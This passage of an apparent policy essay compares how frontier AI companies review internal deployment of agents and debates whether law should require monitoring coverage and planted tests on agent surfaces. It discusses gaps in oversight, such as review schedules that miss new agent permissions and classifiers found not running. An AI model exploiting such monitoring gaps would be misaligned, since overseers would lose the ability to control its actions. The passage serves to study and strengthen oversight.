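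Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, relies more on what the model can do. Once a model reaches certain dangerous capability levels, the company reviews a safety case before releasing it externally. It extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. A small internal trial might not trigger a review, and a new tool or fine-tuning access wouldn't unless it changed the model's abilities enough.

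Anthropic relies heavily on periodic risk reports, which cover internal use. With a fixed schedule, nobody has to decide whether a change is significant. But the August report covered the period to July 15, so if an agent gained access to email on July 16, that change would not be reviewed until the next report, unless another internal rule required an earlier check.

None of the three companies' frameworks clearly requires a review for every new tool, and such a rule would be unworkable because so many tools are already available. A change in permissions would be a better trigger, such as when an agent moves from reading records to changing them, or from internal systems to the open internet. These changes happen much less often than new tools are added, and they are easier to recognize than a "significant" change.

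### Should the law require coverage?

The best reason to require only reports is that lawmakers don't yet know what good coverage looks like, and reports give regulators time to learn which measures work. OpenAI greatly expanded its internal monitoring between March and October 2026, and a law based on the March design could have made the newer one harder to introduce. If the law instead required a certain percentage of coverage, a company might meet it and still leave its hacking evaluations unmonitored.

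Kwon and Casper argue that a rule covering systems that do important work or have access to sensitive infrastructure would target the right systems, but regulators would depend on companies to identify them. They add that a limit on the computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify but might cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

The best reason to require coverage is that a company can report only what it knows. While Anthropic's contractor chats were running without their classifiers, the company could have sent the state a sincere but wrong account of its safeguards. Under SB 53, that account wouldn't have counted as a false statement if Anthropic had made it reasonably and in good faith. A duty to test each safeguard regularly would have required the company to check whether the classifiers were running.

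This is the stronger argument where agents can do serious damage, because the case for requiring only reports is mostly an objection to regulating how monitors are designed. A law could leave that design to developers but require them to list every surface where agents can change live systems or reach the internet, run planted tests on each one, and restrict any that fail. Illinois's auditors could check the list and the test results. Regulators would have to allow exceptions for research that needs an unrestricted model, and the auditors would need enough access to notice surfaces missing from the list.
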